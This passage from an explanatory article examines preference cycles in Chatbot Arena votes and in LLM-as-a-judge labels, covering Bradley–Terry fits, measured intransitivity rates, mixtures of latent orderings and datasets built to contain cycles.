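In each Chatbot Arena vote, a person compares two models' answers to their own prompt. A model's win rate therefore averages over many prompts and many people, and a cycle among models can arise even when people agree about every prompt. Suppose a third of the prompts are about coding, a third about writing and a third about translation, and everyone ranks the models A, B, C for coding, B, C, A for writing and C, A, B for translation. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of the votes.

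Averaging over prompts can also hide cycles. If half the prompts have a majority cycle in one direction and the other half have an equally strong cycle in the opposite direction, every pair of models splits 50 to 50 overall, even though every prompt has a cycle.

Mixing prompts can make the Bradley–Terry model fail even if it fits every individual prompt. Suppose that models A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0 on half the prompts and are equally good on the other half. Overall, A beats B in 69% of votes and B beats C in 69%. From these two figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C in 83% of votes, but the actual figure is 74%. The pooled votes therefore have a cyclic component, although there is no majority cycle on any prompt or in the pooled votes.

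Bakshi and colleagues tried to account for this by giving each model a separate score for each of 20 prompt topics. The multipliers for related models didn't shrink, but prompts within a topic can still differ in ways that matter.

Chatbot Arena also chooses which models meet. According to Bakshi and colleagues, it gives a new model many contests soon after launch, often against its predecessor. The 74 pairs in Xing's network are only 15% of the 496 possible pairs among 32 models, and the votes can't reveal a loop through a pair that has never met. The loop sums can also be misleading if people ask different kinds of questions when different pairs are available. Bakshi and colleagues found little sign of this, as their results hardly changed when they rescored every model each week or adjusted for differences in the mix of prompts.

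### From a poor fit to a majority cycle

A majority cycle always violates the Bradley–Terry model, but the model can also fail without a cycle, as the earlier examples show. Singh and Davidov write that preferences are "likely to be intransitive" once the test has found a cyclic component. But with enough votes, the test will detect even a tiny cyclic component, and the one in Chatbot Arena seems too small to reverse many majorities.

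Xing's estimate suggests what a typical cycle would look like. If three pairs had cyclic components of 0.09 in the same direction, their loop sum would be 0.27. A cycle would require the three models to have nearly equal scores, and its majorities would average about 52%. Confirming it would take around 6,000 votes per pair, about 30 times as many as Xing had. Such cycles could be common among closely matched models even if no one could identify a specific one.

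The stronger the cycles, the better a statistical model that can represent them should predict votes. Bakshi and colleagues tested such models, which give each AI model several numbers instead of one score. On votes held back from training, their prediction error was at most about 0.02% lower overall than with single scores, and it was higher on pairs that were absent from the training data. This is evidence against frequent cycles with large majorities, but not against cycles with majorities of 51% or 52%, which would hardly affect the predictions.

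The measured rate of violations also depends on which kind of transitivity a study tests. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, report that over 70% of player triples in the video game StarCraft II violate stochastic transitivity, according to their best-fitting model. At most about a quarter of the triples in a large tournament can be cycles, so most of these violations must be something else. Their definition also counts cases where player A does better than player B against player C but loses to B, which can happen without a cycle.

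The full Chatbot Arena log would allow a more direct search. Its 2,650 pairs average about 430 decisive votes each, which gives an 80% chance of confirming a given cycle with majorities of 57% or 58%. The most frequently compared pairs, such as the two Llama models, have enough votes to establish majorities of 52%. Researchers could check every triangle for three significant majorities, correct for the number of triangles, and report the share that are cyclic.

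## Cycles in preference labels produced by AI models

Many preference datasets use language models as judges because human labels are expensive and hard to collect at scale. Researchers have found inconsistencies in these models' pairwise comparisons at rates from under 1% to 23%, depending on the model and on how the researchers combined and counted its answers. These rates do not measure majority cycles among people.

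### Who the voters are

If researchers ask one model the same question many times, the voters are repeated samples of that model. The majority is the model's most likely answer, so a cycle means a single rater is inconsistent. More samples improve the estimate of how the model answers, but don't show whether people would agree with it.

When several models vote on the same responses, their majority preferences can form a cycle even if each model is consistent, just as they can with people. But how often this happens depends on which models the researchers chose, and there is no obvious population for those models to represent. Nobody seems to have published a cycle rate for such a panel.

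The voters can also be criteria. A model might rate each response for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, with each criterion counting as one vote. A cycle then means that the criteria conflict, even if the model applies each one consistently.

### Scores and comparisons

UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and each response has its own scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Whether such scores contain a cycle depends on how researchers combine them. Here is an invented example with three responses and three criteria:

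| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

If the criteria vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If researchers average the scores, all three responses tie. Averaging can never produce a cycle, because it gives each response a single score. If all four UltraFeedback criteria voted and none gave equal scores, no three responses could form a cycle either, because that is impossible with four voters.

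Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that scores can still produce a cycle. A language model gives a probability to every possible score, so researchers can compare two responses by which is more likely to get the higher score. Suppose A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each five times out of nine. In tests with two judges and responses from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, at most 0.6% of triples were inconsistent under this method.

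Asking a model to compare responses directly removes most ties, along with the guarantee of a single order that averages provide. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four judges pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them directly. A judge that picks a winner between equally good responses must be relying on something else, such as tone or length, and nothing ensures that those choices fit a single order.

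Having the model rank three responses at once rules out a cycle among them, but its rankings of different sets can still be inconsistent. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to rank A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7% to 17% of samples.

### Measured rates

Tripathi and colleagues also measured how often Llama 3 judges were intransitive when comparing pairs of UltraFeedback responses. They counted a case as intransitive if the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. They varied the order of the responses to reduce the effect of order on the judgments. The 8-billion-parameter model was intransitive on 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter model on 7.6%. For instruction following, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. They name HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings, as a second source, but their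 table gives rates only for UltraFeedback.

The definition does not fully specify what these percentages measure. If the judge could declare a tie between A and C, some of the cases may not be cycles. A sample could also be either a triple or a whole prompt. If a judge chose between each pair at random with equal probability, 25% of triples would be cyclic, but 62.5% of prompts with four responses would contain a cycle. If the percentages cover only triples in which A beats B and B beats C, the chance rate is 50%. The measured rates are well below all three, so the judges are not choosing at random.

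Other studies used different responses and rules. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, an automated test of language models. Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench, and *LFQA-HP-1M* used long answers to questions.

| Study | Judge | Inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8 |
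| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, combining answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8–23.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, combining answers | GPT-4o | 2.2–2.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, averaging probabilities | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3–4.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, averaging probabilities | GPT-4o | 0.3–0.7 |
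| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama 4 | 12.2 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3 |

In each of the first three studies, the stronger judge was more consistent. Newer models have replaced all of these judges, so current rates may well be lower.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much the measured rate of intransitivity depends on how the judge's answers are converted into preferences. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and used two methods to combine the answers. The first took the judge's most likely answer for each order and called the pair a tie if the two answers differed. The second averaged the probabilities behind the answers, which rarely gives an exact tie. Their definition of intransitivity includes cases where A beats B but C ties with both, which is not a cycle. The drop for Llama 3.1 8B from about 22% with the first method to 2% with the second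 is therefore probably due in part to fewer ties.

*LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out triples in which one response wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison can't make them cyclic. If the comparisons came in random order, including these triples would lower Gemini 2.5's cycle rate from 15.3% to about 11%.

Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that having a judge explain its reasoning before choosing made inconsistent preferences more common.

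### Position and chance

Many AI judges favour the response in a particular position, either first or second. As with human raters, this bias can create a cycle if each pair always appears in the same order. Showing each pair equally often in both orders guards against this.

Xu and colleagues presented each pair of responses in both orders and checked whether the preference changed. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one of the three preferences changed for more than 96% of instructions. Its rate of inconsistency was close to the 25% expected from coin flips and hardly depended on which models had written the responses. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% when one model was clearly better than the next and 8.5% when all three were similar. Some inconsistencies remained even where changing the order changed no preference, so position can't be the only cause.

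These inconsistencies largely cancelled out across instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 1,140 triples of 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the whole test. The instructions are effectively the voters in that calculation.

### Several orderings in one model

A model's choices can also form a cycle because it follows different orderings at different times. In the earlier discussion of designers, two factions could not produce a cycle if everyone in a faction ranked the options in the same order. Two orderings can produce one if the model follows one of them less strictly than the other. Here is an example in which a model uses a loose ordering 60% of the time and a strict one 40% of the time:

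| Pair | Loose ordering C, B, A (%) | Strict ordering A, B, C (%) | Pooled choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 27 | 100 | 56 |
| B over C | 27 | 100 | 56 |
| C over A | 88 | 0 | 53 |

Neither ordering contains a cycle, but the pooled choices do. They match the strict ordering on neighbouring options, where the loose ordering has only a mild preference, and match the loose ordering on A against C, where its preference is strong.

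Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that this often happens in language models. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair in both orders with four versions of the prompt, and sampled each combination repeatedly.

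The study first tested whether a single ordering with random noise could explain the choices, by counting violations of strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly every case there were too many violations for that explanation to hold. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. These choices form a cycle, but most violations need not involve one, since the 60/20/20 population also violates strong stochastic transitivity and has no cycle. The study does not report a cycle rate. It also gives two violation rates for DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations, 5.7% in the main text and 42% in the appendix.

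Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each choice, the model is assumed to pick ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise chooses according to the scores $\theta_{ik}$ in that ordering:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right].$$

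The fitting procedure looks for up to five sets of scores that together reproduce the choices. Three items would provide too little information to do this. With 50 items, each score has to fit 49 comparisons, so a pattern that recurs across many pairs can reveal a second ordering. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five.

Nine of the 28 combinations of model and task showed essentially one ordering. The others showed the equivalent of about 1.6 to 4.9 equally common orderings. Some of these orderings seem to reflect mistakes rather than values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest city in two orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, but as the 41st-largest in its main one.

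The researchers also fitted the mixture to human answers to the car dilemmas. An ordering that favored children and pregnant women had 59% of the weight, and one that favored doctors and executives had 26%. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which was similar to the 59% ordering.

### How much the mixture explains

Chawla and colleagues tested the models' predictions by leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitting the models to the rest, and measuring the squared error on the omitted pairs. The mixture did at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The paper plots these gains but gives no overall figure.

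The pattern only partly supports the explanation. Most of the models also had several orderings for jokes and city populations, but the extra orderings barely improved predictions there. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had the largest reported excess of transitivity violations but only one ordering in the fitted mixture, so something other than multiple orderings must have caused those violations. Better predictions could also come from the mixture's extra flexibility. A fairer test would compare it with an equally flexible model that allows cycles without assuming several orderings.

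The order in which the options are presented could explain some of the remaining violations. The pooled data use both orders equally, so a constant preference for the first option can't create a violation in them. But they also mix prompt wordings, and each wording might produce a different ranking. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately for each wording and order, and still found violations. But when only one order is used, position bias can create violations by itself. Keeping the wording constant while averaging over both orders would address both problems.

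A mixture of consistent orderings, like a group of consistent people, can't produce a cycle in which all three majorities are above two thirds, so a cycle with three 90% majorities would need another explanation. Purely random answers couldn't explain it either, because they would approach an even split as the number of samples grew.

A more direct test would be to ask a model for all three comparisons in one answer. If the model follows one ordering at a time, each answer should be consistent, but the ordering should vary between answers. This result wouldn't be conclusive, because a model might also adjust its later choices to match its earlier ones. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the orderings in models' written reasoning or internal activity.

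### Datasets built to contain cycles

Researchers sometimes create cycles deliberately to test whether a preference model can represent them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* does this with UltraFeedback by selecting three responses such that A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third, and labeling each pair accordingly.

Such cycles can't be used to estimate a cycle rate, as the invented scores from earlier show. A beats B on helpfulness, B beats C on honesty and C beats A on truthfulness, which gives one cycle. But B also beats A on honesty, C beats B on truthfulness and A beats C on helpfulness, so the same scores also give the opposite cycle. Each label depends on the criterion the researchers chose for that pair, not on a majority of criteria or people. The researchers also keep only prompts that allow a cycle, so every prompt in the finished dataset has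 one.

These datasets are still useful for comparing methods. In one version, a fourth response beats the other three, so three of the six pairs include this clear winner. A model that learns only those three pairs and guesses the rest gets 75% right. A model with one score per response can get at most five of the six pairs right. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports that its method, which adds a cyclic component to an ordinary score, learned the clear winner faster and reached higher final accuracy than an earlier method designed for cycles.

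On RewardBench 2, which was not built to contain cycles, the same method scored only 0.85 to 1.23 percentage points higher than the best alternative. This gain may not come from cycles, because the researchers found that the part of the model intended for cycles may also have learned some of the ordinary ranking.
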